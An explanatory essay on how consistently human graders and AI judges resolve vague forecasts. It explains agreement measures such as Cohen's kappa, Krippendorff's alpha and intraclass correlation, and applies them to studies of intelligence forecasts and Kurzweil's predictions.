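# How reliably people and AI judges grade vague predictions

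## Vague predictions and the measures of agreement between graders

A prediction is vague when people who know the same facts can still disagree about whether it came true. Many forecasts are vague, especially those about international politics, and this makes it hard to measure how good a forecaster is. If two careful graders would disagree about which predictions came true, the forecaster's record depends partly on who graded them.

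Stratfor, a private company that sells analysis of world affairs, predicted in its forecast for 2006 that the crisis over Iran's nuclear program "likely will result in Tehran eventually backing down". Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) point out in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* that readers could disagree about whether a negotiated settlement made this true. Suppose Iran accepts limits on enriching uranium and other governments lift their sanctions in return. Two readers who know all the facts could still grade the forecast differently. One might mark it true because Iran gave up something it had insisted on keeping, while the other might mark it false because Iran kept part of the program and got sanctions lifted in exchange for the rest.

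A prediction's resolution is the decision that it came true, did not come true, or cannot be decided. A person who makes that decision is a grader. Language models now make some of these decisions too, and a model used this way is an AI judge. Resolution criteria are rules, written in advance, for what will count as the prediction coming true. For the Tehran prediction, a criterion might be "true if international inspectors report before the end of 2006 that Iran has suspended enrichment". Stratfor's sentence includes no such criterion, and "eventually" does not set a deadline.

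Besides being vague about the event ("backing down"), the sentence is vague about how probable the event is ("likely"). Lehner and colleagues cite research in which people's readings of "likely" ranged from 0.3 to 0.8. If Iran plainly did back down, a reader who takes "likely" to mean 0.8 thinks the forecaster missed by 0.2, while a reader who takes it to mean 0.3 thinks the miss was 0.7, even though they agree about what happened. Writing "80%" instead of "likely" fixes this problem but leaves "backing down" just as vague. Lehner and colleagues therefore had some people read the forecasts and assign probabilities, while others, who never saw the forecasts, investigated whether each event had occurred. For the event that Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq, three readers gave probabilities of 0.70, 0.30 and 0.50, and the two graders disagreed about whether it had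 happened.

### Whether a borderline case has an answer

Philosophers would call the Iranian settlement a borderline case of "backing down", and they disagree about what borderline cases are.

On the epistemic view, a vague sentence about a borderline case is true or false, "and we cannot know which" (Williamson, 1997, *Précis of "Vagueness"*). So there is a largest concession a government can make without backing down. That is hard to believe, but it resolves the sorites paradox, which the ancients told about heaps of sand. If one tiny extra concession could never turn standing firm into backing down, a government could reach total surrender through a long enough series of tiny concessions without ever backing down. If there is a sharp boundary, even a hidden one, then one of those concessions does turn standing firm into backing down.

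On the rival view, no fact settles the matter. Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, asks whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full". Someone who knew every relevant fact about the glass would still not want to say yes or no, and "I don't know" would mislead, since it suggests they couldn't see the glass well. Wright (1994), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, adds that competent judges may permissibly disagree about such a case. Wright holds that a statement's being borderline is compatible with either verdict, whereas the common idea that a borderline statement is neither true nor false would make both verdicts mistaken.

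The number of mistakes in a set of grades depends on which of these positions is right. Suppose two graders give opposite verdicts on ten borderline predictions. If Williamson is right, they have made ten errors, one on each prediction. If Wright is right, they may have made none. If borderline statements are neither true nor false, they have made twenty, because the correct grade for every prediction was "cannot be decided".

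The epistemic view is less reassuring for someone running a forecasting contest than it first looks, because the hidden answer is unknowable by hypothesis, even with more graders or better experts. On any of these views, though, more graders or better experts can resolve cases that only look borderline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes relative borderline cases, where the means of answering the question are incomplete, from absolute ones, where the question itself is incomplete. In a relative case, an onlooker may be unable to tell whether a boy is obese until somebody calculates his body mass index. Similarly, opening an archive would settle some disputes about Iran, but others would remain even after every document in it had been read. Graders' own reports may not distinguish the two kinds of case. For example, the "I don't know" option that Lehner and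 colleagues offered covered both graders who lacked the facts and statements too vague to settle with any amount of knowledge.

Resolution criteria replace the vague question with a different one rather than finding its hidden boundary. The encyclopedia's example is the word "child". A speaker cannot make it literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it, so someone who draws the line there is departing from the literal meaning for a purpose. An organiser who rules that "backing down" means "suspends enrichment by December" does the same. This is reasonable if the forecasters are told before they forecast.

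Where no such rule exists, the form of the answer sheet can itself create disagreement. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study indeterminate items, which have more than one correct grade. They trace variation between human graders to differences of interpretation, lapses of attention, and the requirement to pick one option when graders think several are reasonable. Two graders who both think "true" and "false" equally defensible, and who each toss a coin, will disagree half the time even though they hold the same opinion. If both habitually write "false" when in doubt, they will agree every time, and their grades will not show that the item was indeterminate. Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting graders mark every answer they find reasonable, which would reveal the indeterminacy in both cases.

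### Four measures

Measuring disagreement does not require a theory of vagueness. It takes two or more graders who work on the same items without consulting each other. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two graders give the same grade:

percent agreement = items with the same grade / all items

Percent agreement can be high even if one observer answers without looking at the items. The medical statistician Bland gives an artificial example in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*. Observer A answers yes to 20 of 100 items and no to the other 80, while observer C answers no to all of them. A and C agree on 80% of the items.

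Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement that luck would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement we would expect if each grader assigned grades at random but kept their own proportions of "true" and "false". It equals the product of the two graders' shares of "true" plus the product of their shares of "false". The numerator of the formula is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the most agreement beyond chance that was possible. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below it. For A and C, chance agreement is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, which is the same as their actual agreement, so kappa is 0.

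Cohen's version handles two graders who have both graded everything. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of graders, gaps in the grades, and scales with an order to them. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average distance between grades that different people gave the same item. Expected disagreement is the average distance between grades drawn at random from all the grades, regardless of item. For true-or-false grades, the distance is 0 if two grades match and 1 if they differ. On a five-point scale from "true" through "I don't know" to "false", an analyst might use the squared difference, so that a one-step disagreement counts as 1 and a disagreement between "true" and "false" counts as 16.

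For numerical scores, such as the probabilities that readers attach to "likely", the usual measure is the intraclass correlation. It is the share of all the variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the items:

intraclass correlation = variance between items / (variance between items + variance from graders and error)

Suppose readers' estimates of any one forecast have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the forecasts themselves vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the correlation is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01), or 0.90. If nearly every forecast amounts to "likely" and the standard deviation between forecasts is only 0.1, the correlation falls to 0.50, even though readers' estimates of each forecast vary no more than before.

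In *Counting on Consensus*, James (2026) explains how the versions of the intraclass correlation differ. Some count it as disagreement when one grader always scores 0.1 higher than the others, while others ignore a constant gap like that. Some measure the reliability of a single grader, and others measure the reliability of a panel's average, which is steadier. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of how people and models grade answers, alpha for one annotator's grade was 0.571, while the intraclass correlation for the panel's average was 0.802. Someone who saw only the second figure could easily overestimate how consistent the individual annotators were.

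### The same agreement with two values of kappa

Suppose two graders resolve two sets of 100 predictions and agree on 90 in each set. About half the predictions came true in one set, and hardly any did in the other. In both sets, only the first grader says "true" for five of the ten disputed predictions, and only the second does for the other five.

| | Half come true | Few come true |
|---|---|---|
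| Both say true | 45 | 2 |
| Both say false | 45 | 88 |
| They differ | 10 | 10 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Alpha | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Agreement on "true" | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Agreement on "false" | 0.90 | 0.95 |

In the balanced set, each grader says "true" 50 times, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. In the lopsided set, each grader says "true" 7 times. Chance agreement rises to 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.87, because two graders who nearly always say "false" will usually match by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23.

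The graders did not necessarily do worse on the second set, because the same two people, equally accurate on every item, could have produced both columns. Bland gives a formula for kappa when two graders each get the right answer with a fixed probability and err independently. Graders who are right 94.7% of the time will agree on 90% of items, whatever share of the predictions came true. By Bland's formula, their kappa is 0.80 if half the predictions came true and 0.23 if about 2% did.

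de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, draw a strong conclusion from cases like this. They construct two tables, modelled on a study of X-rays from 46 arthritis patients, in which two rheumatologists agree 82.6% of the time. Kappa is 0.45 in one and 0.63 in the other. Percent agreement, they argue, is an absolute measure, while kappa is relative to the variety in the sample, much as bathroom scales that are off by half a kilogram will do for adults and not for newborns. A doctor who wonders whether a colleague would confirm a diagnosis wants the absolute measure. They recommend reporting agreement separately for each verdict, as the last two rows of the table do. Agreement on "true" is twice the number of items both graders marked true, divided by that same number plus the number of disagreements: 4 / 14, or 0.29, in the lopsided set.

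The 0.29 also supports kappa. Under Bland's assumptions, each grader in the lopsided set says "true" 7 times when only about 2 predictions came true, so roughly three in four of those verdicts are wrong. The 90% agreement would mislead anyone who cares about the rare successes, which are often the point of bold forecasts, while the kappa of 0.23 gives fair warning of the errors.

Kappa gives odder results at the extremes. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which tested the extraction of legal issues from court decisions, reports a kappa of −0.11 on one rating scale, although 78.6% of the grades matched exactly and the rest were one point apart. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media commentary on AI harms, kappa fell to 0.000 wherever one annotator gave the dominant answer to every item. The paper treats that zero as an artefact of lopsided data, while Bland, using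 the example of Observer C, treats the same result as kappa working properly. Both readings are possible, because when every item is correct, an annotator who checks each one gives the same grades as one who marks everything "correct" without looking. No formula can distinguish the two, so the remedy is to add items whose right answer is the rare one.

Some researchers switch to Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement stays low when one answer dominates. On the lopsided set above, AC1 is 0.89. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports a kappa of 0.411 and an AC1 of 0.846 for the same grades, on a question that annotators answered "yes" only 11.8% of the time. The choice of which measure to report can therefore change how reliable the graders appear.

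### What counts as good agreement

Most papers take their labels for kappa from Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. Values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and above that "almost perfect". Landis and Koch introduced the labels to discuss one example, two neurologists diagnosing multiple sclerosis, and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". Standards for the other measures tend to be stricter. Krippendorff usually requires an alpha of 0.80 but allows tentative conclusions from 0.667, and James gives 0.75 as a common threshold for strong reliability with the intraclass correlation.

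The obvious objection to fixed cut-offs is that agreement between the same two graders is "substantial" in the left column of the table and "fair" in the right, though their accuracy hasn't changed. Bland adds that what counts as good agreement depends on what the grades are for. A kappa of 0.6 might be good enough for comparing two large groups of forecasters but unacceptable for deciding who wins a prize on a single question. James reports another objection, that fixed cut-offs are too rigid for subjective tasks, where some disagreement is legitimate.

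Kappa is also subject to sampling error, which papers often leave out. By Bland's approximate formula, the 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.80 runs from 0.68 to 0.92. For the kappa of 0.23, it runs from −0.22 to 0.68, or from "poor" to "substantial". A sample of a hundred predictions can't support any of the labels if only a handful came true.

A reliability figure depends on both the graders and the items they grade. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which a standard coefficient was 0.52 for an AI judge and would also have been 0.52 for a scorer that made no errors. The set of answers largely determined the coefficient. So a kappa from one collection of predictions is a poor guide to how the same graders would do on another, and comparing kappas across studies is risky unless the mix of outcomes is similar.

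### Reliability and validity

All of these measures concern reliability, meaning how consistently people grade. Validity is whether the grades measure what they are meant to measure.

A grader could resolve every prediction that some government will back down by one quick rule: "true" if the government signed an agreement, "false" if it did not. The grader would give the same verdicts in June as in March, and a colleague who learned the rule would reproduce all of them. As long as the verdicts included both "true" and "false", percent agreement would be 100% and kappa would be 1. But the rule gives the wrong verdict when the government signs an agreement in which the other side made all the concessions, and when the government quietly retreats and signs nothing. Both kinds of case are clear, so no view of vagueness excuses the mistakes. Because the two graders share these errors, comparing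 their grades will never reveal them.

James warns that oversimplified guidelines can produce high agreement, and that low agreement may reflect real ambiguity in the items. An organiser who keeps tightening the instructions until the graders agree may be making the grades more reliable but less valid. Some tightening is worth that loss, since forecasters can at least aim at a clear rule, but a rise in kappa doesn't show whether the tightening was worthwhile.

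AI judges make the distinction easy to see because they can repeat their own grades so exactly. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point out in *Reliability without Validity* that a judge that always prefers the first of two answers would agree with itself perfectly if it graded the same pairs again in the same order. Only swapping the answers would expose the bias. Two of the models they tested came close to this. Their consistency across repeated runs was above 0.95, but they favoured one position by more than 60 to 40 when shown every pair in both orders.

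Testing validity requires evidence from outside the grades, such as cases whose answer is beyond dispute. On the no-fact view, a borderline item has no correct grade, so the test has to use the clear cases on either side of it. Another approach is to change the facts and see whether the verdict changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that a judge can be stable and free of every surface bias yet tested, and still miss a change in what it is supposed to measure. The signature-counting grader would fail this test, because its verdict would still be "true" if the settlement were rewritten so that the other governments conceded everything and Iran nothing, with the signatures kept.

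## How often human graders disagree

Few researchers check old forecasts, and fewer still have several people grade the same vague forecasts independently. The existing studies mostly cover forecasts by intelligence analysts and by writers who predict future technology.

### Forecasts by intelligence analysts

Lehner and colleagues took 237 predicted events from 14 documents. Nine of the documents were Stratfor forecasts, and three came from Jane's, a publisher known for its catalogues of military hardware. The other two were the declassified key judgments of National Intelligence Estimates, which give the joint view of the US intelligence agencies. They kept events that would obviously be hard to resolve and stayed close to the documents' wording.

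Two graders, and sometimes three, then investigated each event separately. They were either subject experts or document researchers, who are skilled at finding information, and every document had at least one subject expert. The graders read a past-tense description of each event that didn't reveal whether the document had predicted it would happen. They answered on a five-point scale, but Lehner and colleagues counted "not sure, but I tend to think that it occurred" as "true". When two graders both gave a verdict, counting such tentative answers, they agreed 79% of the time.

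Lehner and colleagues report percent agreement rather than kappa, but kappa can be roughly estimated from their totals. They ended up with 115 true events and 72 false ones, or 61.5% and 38.5%. If each grader used the two verdicts in those proportions, chance agreement is 0.615 × 0.615 + 0.385 × 0.385 = 0.526, and kappa is (0.79 − 0.526) / (1 − 0.526), or about 0.56. The graders' own proportions may have differed from the final ones, but this matters little, since an even split would give a kappa of 0.58 and a 70–30 split would give 0.50. Sampling error matters more, since the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.45 to 0.67 even if two graders gave verdicts on all 237 events, and would be wider with fewer events.

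The 79% also leaves out every event on which one of the two graders answered "I don't know". Lehner and colleagues print the grades for six events from the estimate on Iraq. Both graders gave a verdict on only three of these, and they agreed on two. Across all the documents, 50 of the 237 events (21%) ended with no verdict, because no grader gave one or because the graders disagreed. Many more would have ended that way if Lehner and colleagues had not accepted one grader's verdict when the other did not know. They used this rule to decide whether outside actors had been "a major driver of violence" in Iraq.

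Three of the readers who assigned probabilities read all 14 documents, and all three had long experience in intelligence or national policy. They rarely found the task impossible, and all three gave a number for 201 of the 237 events. Their single-reader intraclass correlation was 0.70. This measure counts a constant gap between readers as disagreement, and one reader's probabilities averaged 0.71 while another's averaged 0.62.

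Three more people read the two National Intelligence Estimates. For the 50 events on which all six readers gave a number, the correlation was 0.62. The correlation may have dropped because of the new readers, one of whom had a legal background, or because the estimates used a narrower range of probabilities than the Stratfor forecasts did.

Lehner and colleagues averaged the readers' numbers before using them. If one reader's reliability is r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over n readers:

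reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula gives 0.88 for three readers at 0.70 and 0.91 for six readers at 0.62. It assumes that readers' errors are independent, but averaging does not remove a misreading they all share.

The same pattern appears when people grade how well a report is argued. In *Better Together*, fifteen people scored the reasoning in 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems, using a scoring guide based on the US intelligence community's official standards. They had trained and practiced applying the guide consistently, but the reliability of their individual scores was still poor. Averaging the scores raised it to good to excellent. The study recommends using at least three raters for real reports.

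Even forecasts with numeric probabilities can be hard to resolve. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts with numeric probabilities that an intelligence unit had made over about six years. The analysts generally tried to be specific because policy makers would act on their forecasts, but the experts who tracked the outcomes could not clearly determine whether about 20% of the numeric forecasts had come true, typically because the event was too loosely defined. Mandel and Barnes left these out of their main results. One of their sample forecasts gives a 9 in 10 chance that distrust will keep a "relationship of convenience" between a country and an armed group or other body from becoming a stronger alliance, which leaves the grader to decide what counts as a stronger alliance.

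Vague questions can look much easier to grade when there is only a single grader. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) turned passages from 41 intelligence reports into questions for a prediction market, where participants bet points on what would happen. Of these questions, 71 had precise definitions. A typical one defined a "lethal confrontation" between two groups as at least 100 deaths within a week, with at least 10 on each side. The other 28 kept the reports' fuzzy language, like whether "elements of" one group would "seek to confront" another's militia. The market's administrators resolved all 28 fuzzy questions at their own discretion.

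Those 28 questions may have been easier than the events Lehner and colleagues studied, or the administrators may have had better information. Two administrators working separately might also have disagreed on several of the questions. Because each question was resolved only once, the record would look the same in all three cases.

### Two volunteer gradings of Kurzweil

The futurist Ray Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009 and 2019 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Stuart Armstrong, a researcher, split the predictions into separate statements and asked online volunteers to grade them as 1 (true), 2 (weakly true), 3 (cannot decide), 4 (weakly false) or 5 (false).

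The list of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 had 172 statements. According to Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* (2013), 18 people offered to grade them and nine did. Each volunteer received the statements in a different random order and could stop at any point. One graded all 172 and another only 10. Together they gave 531 grades, about three per statement. In the companion post, *Assessing Kurzweil: the results*, Armstrong counts 42% of the grades as true or weakly true and 46% as false or weakly false. The volunteer who graded everything supplied nearly a third of the grades, but weighting the nine volunteers equally changed the result very little.

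A second group of volunteers, on a website called Youtopia, gave 204 grades using nearly the same instructions. They were much harsher than the first group. Of their grades, 30% were true or weakly true and 57% were false or weakly false. The two groups were undecided about equally often, in 12% and 13% of their grades.

Both groups graded the same statements, except for one accidentally missing from Youtopia's list, so the 12-percentage-point gap mostly reflects differences between the graders. About five people graded for Youtopia, and one or two strict graders could account for much of the gap.

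The gap also puts only a lower limit on the disagreement. If the first group accepted everything the second group accepted, plus some more, one group's grader would accept a statement that the other's rejected about 12% of the time. But the second group probably also accepted some statements that the first rejected. Those cases cancel out in the totals, so the groups could disagree far more than 12% of the time. We can't measure the true rate from the 33 second opinions in the Youtopia data, because the people who gave them could see the first grade.

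Other graders disagreed even more. Kurzweil counted 102 of 108 of his own predictions as correct, while Dan Luu put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7% in *Futurist predictions*, though they did not grade the same list.

Armstrong gathered far more grades per statement for the 2019 predictions. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) describes 105 statements and 34 volunteers, 24 of whom graded the whole list. The volunteers gave 3,078 grades, or about 29 per statement. Armstrong measured disagreement by the standard deviation of each statement's grades. This is 0 if everyone gives the same grade, 1.4 if the grades are spread equally over the five options, and 2 if half the graders say "true" and half say "false". The average over the 105 statements was 0.97.

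| Statement about 2019, abridged | How the volunteers graded it |
|---|---|
| Phone calls routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eyes | All said "false" |
| The human underclass continues as an issue | Average grade 1.3, the closest to "true" |
| Computers are largely invisible and embedded everywhere | Standard deviation 0.84 |
| Electronic devices have fully replaced rotating memories | Standard deviation 1.6 |
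| A student's not having a computer is rarely an issue | Standard deviation 1.7, the highest |
| It is fully recognized that the brain has many specialized regions | Over 46% could not decide |

The volunteers were unanimous on five statements and called all five false. This is closer to one agreement than to five, because the statements all concern virtual reality, and anyone who thought convincing virtual reality had not arrived by 2019 would have rejected them all.

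Graders didn't unanimously call any statement "true", not even the one about the underclass. Its average of 1.3 means that between 8% and 30% of graders chose another answer, depending on how far from "true" their answers were. Graders were more likely to agree unanimously on "false" on this list, since about half of all grades were "false".

The grades for the prediction about students' computers had a standard deviation of 1.7. That is higher than an even spread would produce, so the graders must have bunched at the two ends of the scale. If they had used only "true" and "false", about a quarter would have chosen one answer and three quarters the other.

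An average of 0.97 is harder to picture because very different patterns can produce it. For example, 60% of graders might call a statement false while 40% cannot decide, or 94% might call it false and 6% true. The second pattern is possible because squaring the differences gives a few distant grades a lot of weight. A handful of volunteers who misremembered the scale and used 5 for "true" could therefore have inflated the figure. At least the 24 who graded everything did not do this throughout, because each gave a 5 to all five unanimous statements.

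Armstrong's figures also allow a rough estimate of alpha. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the overall distribution: 12% "true", 12% "weakly true", 10% "cannot decide", 15% "weakly false" and 52% "false". (The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.) Grades with that distribution have a variance of about 2.13. The variance among grades of the same statement averages at least 0.97 squared, or 0.94, because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. With squared differences, alpha is 1 minus the second variance divided by the first:

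alpha ≤ 1 − 0.94 / 2.13 = 0.56

A small correction for the limited number of graders brings this down to 0.54, so alpha is at most about 0.55.

The true alpha is probably lower, because some statements divided the volunteers much more than others did. If the 105 standard deviations had a standard deviation of 0.4, alpha would be about 0.47. Given the published average and range, alpha could be as low as about 0.2, but only if the volunteers either agreed completely on each statement or disagreed as much as they did on the one about students' computers.

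The average grade for each statement is much more dependable than one volunteer's grade. With 29 graders, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.97 if alpha is 0.55, and 0.88 even if alpha is only 0.2. Another 34 volunteers from the same places would very likely have ranked the statements in almost the same order. Volunteers from elsewhere might have ranked them differently, as the Youtopia grades for 2009 suggest.

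### Expert panels on technology forecasts

Armstrong's volunteers were not chosen for their expertise, so some of their disagreement may come from not knowing the facts. Two other studies used experts.

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* (1967) listed one hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel of technologists grade the list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), which concludes that fewer than half of the forecasts were good and timely. According to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), the panel consisted of eight experts with industrial and academic backgrounds, who each graded all the forecasts independently. Based on their combined grades, about 45% of the forecasts were accurate.

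Muehlhauser reports that the experts "differed greatly" in how many forecasts they thought had come true. Their agreement was good on forecasts with a clear meaning, such as direct satellite broadcasts to home receivers, but poor on ambiguous ones, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit.

Part of the spread may come from the scale. Its five grades were "Bingo" for a remarkable prediction that had come true, "Okay" for a good prediction that had come true, "Not Yet", "Oops" for a prediction that was just wrong, and "What?" for one that seemed absurd. Two experts who agreed that something had happened could still disagree about whether predicting it was remarkable.

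The scale also affected how many forecasts counted as accurate, because a forecast needed an average grade of 2 or lower. Suppose seven experts answer "Okay" and the eighth answers "Not Yet". The average is 17 / 8, or 2.125, so the forecast counts as inaccurate even though seven of the eight think it came true. If one of the seven answers "Bingo" instead, the average drops to 2.0 and the forecast counts as accurate, although the same seven experts think it came true. Muehlhauser notes that averaging such grades is technically inappropriate, but guesses that it didn't affect the overall picture much.

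The second panel graded a more carefully prepared list. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. Their ten graders were senior civilian scientists employed by the US Army, each with a doctorate and 20 to 30 years of experience. Graders could skip forecasts outside their fields, so each forecast received between four and ten grades, for a total of 637.

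Before grading began, Kott and Perconti dropped statements that were too vague to assess, such as "growing role of information", removed the forecasters' qualifications, and reworded what was left. They also decided that a forecast would count as entirely true if by 2020, somewhere in the developed world, the predicted system had passed its tests and demonstrations, was on sale, or was in use at least experimentally. Graders could give partial credit, but most grades were 0 or 1.

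Kott and Perconti describe the agreement between graders as high, considering how vague many of the forecasts remained. On many forecasts all the experts gave the same grade, but on others they disagreed. In one example they print, six of eight experts gave full marks to the forecast that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, one gave it 0.7, and one gave it 0. In another, six of seven gave half marks to a forecast about tilt-rotor combat aircraft, and the seventh gave it 0.

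Six of the eight experts gave the unmanned tank prediction the same grade, a majority of 75%, but only 15 of the 28 possible pairs of experts, or 54%, agreed. The 79% in Lehner and colleagues' study is also the share of pairs that agreed, so it shows closer agreement than a 79% majority on a panel would.

When the experts disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing grade, giving extra weight to the people who knew the field best and to clear published evidence. This is a sensible way to reach one grade, and perhaps better than averaging if the dissenters were less informed, but it removes the disagreement from the final figures. After this step, 71 of the 81 forecasts had a grade of exactly 0 or 1, which makes the forecasts look more clear-cut than they were to the graders.

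### The results on one scale

Kappa, alpha and the intraclass correlation can be compared on roughly the same scale. Alpha calculated with squared differences nearly equals the intraclass correlation for a single grader. For true-or-false verdicts by two graders with similar grading habits, kappa nearly equals alpha. The values marked "estimate" come from the calculations above, and none of the studies published them.

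| Task | Graders per item | No verdict | Agreement between single graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the event happen? (Lehner and colleagues) | 2 or 3 | 21% of events | kappa 0.56 (estimate) |
| How probable did the document make it? (Lehner and colleagues) | 3 | – | correlation 0.70 |
| The same, for two National Intelligence Estimates | 6 | – | correlation 0.62 |
| Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, first group | about 3 | 12% of grades | – |
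| Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 | about 29 | 10% of grades | alpha at most 0.55 (estimate) |
| Numeric intelligence forecasts (Mandel and Barnes) | – | about 20% of forecasts | – |

Both estimates of how well graders agree on whether a prediction came true fall in Landis and Koch's "moderate" band and below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667. They are so close by coincidence. The first is a central estimate from true-or-false verdicts, excluding undecided cases. The second is an upper limit from a five-point scale that treats "cannot decide" as the middle grade. The mix of items also differs, since most of the events in the intelligence documents happened and most of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did not come true.

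For comparison, *Crowdsourcing the Measurement of Interstate Conflict* had three experts classify military incidents between states. Their kappa was 0.78 for which state started the incident, 0.76 for which state was the target, and 0.70 for the main military action. These experts were sorting events into categories and didn't have to interpret a forecaster's wording. Their figures suggest that people grading world affairs can reach noticeably higher agreement than 0.56, but not that agreement would be near perfect if all forecasts were clear.

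The readers in Lehner and colleagues' study also had higher agreement scores than the graders. They seem to have agreed about how probable a document made an event at least as well as the graders agreed about whether an event took place. This is a little surprising, because words like "likely" are the best-known example of vagueness in forecasts. The comparison is loose, since the two groups had different tasks and only the graders had to find their own evidence.

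The share of items without a verdict depends heavily on the rules for reaching one. Lehner and colleagues needed only one grader to commit to an answer, and they still had none for a fifth of the events. Armstrong's figures count individual grades, so they don't show how much doubt varied between statements. On average, 10% of the grades for 2019 were "cannot decide", but for the statement about the brain's specialized regions, nearly half were.

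These figures can help an organiser decide how many people to hire to grade vague predictions. If a single grader's reliability is 0.55, the average of two graders has a reliability of 0.71, three reach 0.79, and four reach 0.83, which is above Krippendorff's usual standard of 0.80. These reliabilities apply to the average grade, such as "three of the four said true". Converting that average to a plain "true" loses some of the gain and treats a three-to-one split the same as unanimous agreement.

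## Where the disagreement comes from

A grader has to decide what the prediction is, what its words mean, what date and place it covers, what happened, and how much credit a near miss deserves. Two careful people can disagree on any of these questions, and a grade of "false" alone does not show which one they disagreed on.

Organisers can try to settle some of these decisions in advance. When Armstrong recruited volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, he gave them seven instructions, which he prints in full in *Assessing Kurzweil*.

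### From a text to a verdict

To grade a book of forecasts, someone must first divide it into separate predictions. Armstrong divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for that year in the same book and judged 127 of them (86%) correct or "essentially correct". IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* tabulates another of his self-assessments, in which he accepted 102 of 108 predictions from the book (94%). He may have changed his mind about some predictions between the two assessments, but dividing a text differently can change the score by itself.

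Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list splits this into two statements. One volunteer marked the statement about intelligent roads false and the one about local roads true, then asked in the comments on *Assessing Kurzweil* why they counted separately. Counting them separately makes Kurzweil half right instead of wrong. Another commenter defended the split because "A, though B" asserts both A and B. A third replied that anyone who says intelligent roads are mainly for long trips has already implied that local roads are conventional, so the second statement adds almost no information and shouldn't earn a point.

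When a forecaster writes long sentences with several parts, accuracy scores can differ widely depending on whether graders score each part or the whole prediction. If every prediction has three parts, each with an independent 70% chance of coming true, someone who grades the parts separately will report about 70% accuracy. Someone who requires every part to be right will report about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), even if the two graders agree on every fact. One commenter on Armstrong's grades put Kurzweil's accuracy at 10–20%, while Armstrong had found at least half of the predictions right, and gave this difference in method as the main reason.

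Armstrong also told his volunteers to grade each statement independently of the others. The second group, on Youtopia, did not get this instruction, so a volunteer there might have rejected the statement about local roads because the one before it was false. This may partly explain why the Youtopia group was harsher, but the totals can't show how much.

Words of degree also cause disagreement. Armstrong called resolving unclear terms perhaps the most important part of the job. He told volunteers to decide for themselves what words like "many", "most" and "routinely" mean, for example by asking how they would have imagined, in 1999, a future in which people "routinely" use mobile phones. He also told them to give predictions no benefit of the doubt. His example was the prophecy "Two mighty towers will fall". It now seems to refer to the attacks of September 11, 2001, but it would fit the decline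 of two institutions or a film of Tolkien's *The Two Towers* equally well.

Volunteers can follow both instructions and still disagree. One might decide that "routinely" means most people do it every week, while another decides it means nobody is surprised to see it. Both can sincerely believe that a reader in 1999 would have understood the word their way, so neither is being generous to Kurzweil. They will still disagree about every technology that is familiar but not yet used by most people. The ban on generosity also stops volunteers from reading a doubtful statement as true out of kindness, but none of the seven instructions stops them from reading it as false out of suspicion.

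Kurzweil seems to have a very low threshold for words like "common". A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* complained that he uses "common" for anything on sale, whatever its price or popularity. For instance, Kurzweil predicted that phones that translate speech would be "commonly used". He defends this by noting that he did not write "ubiquitous", and that one translation app topped the iPhone chart in Japan a few days after its launch there.

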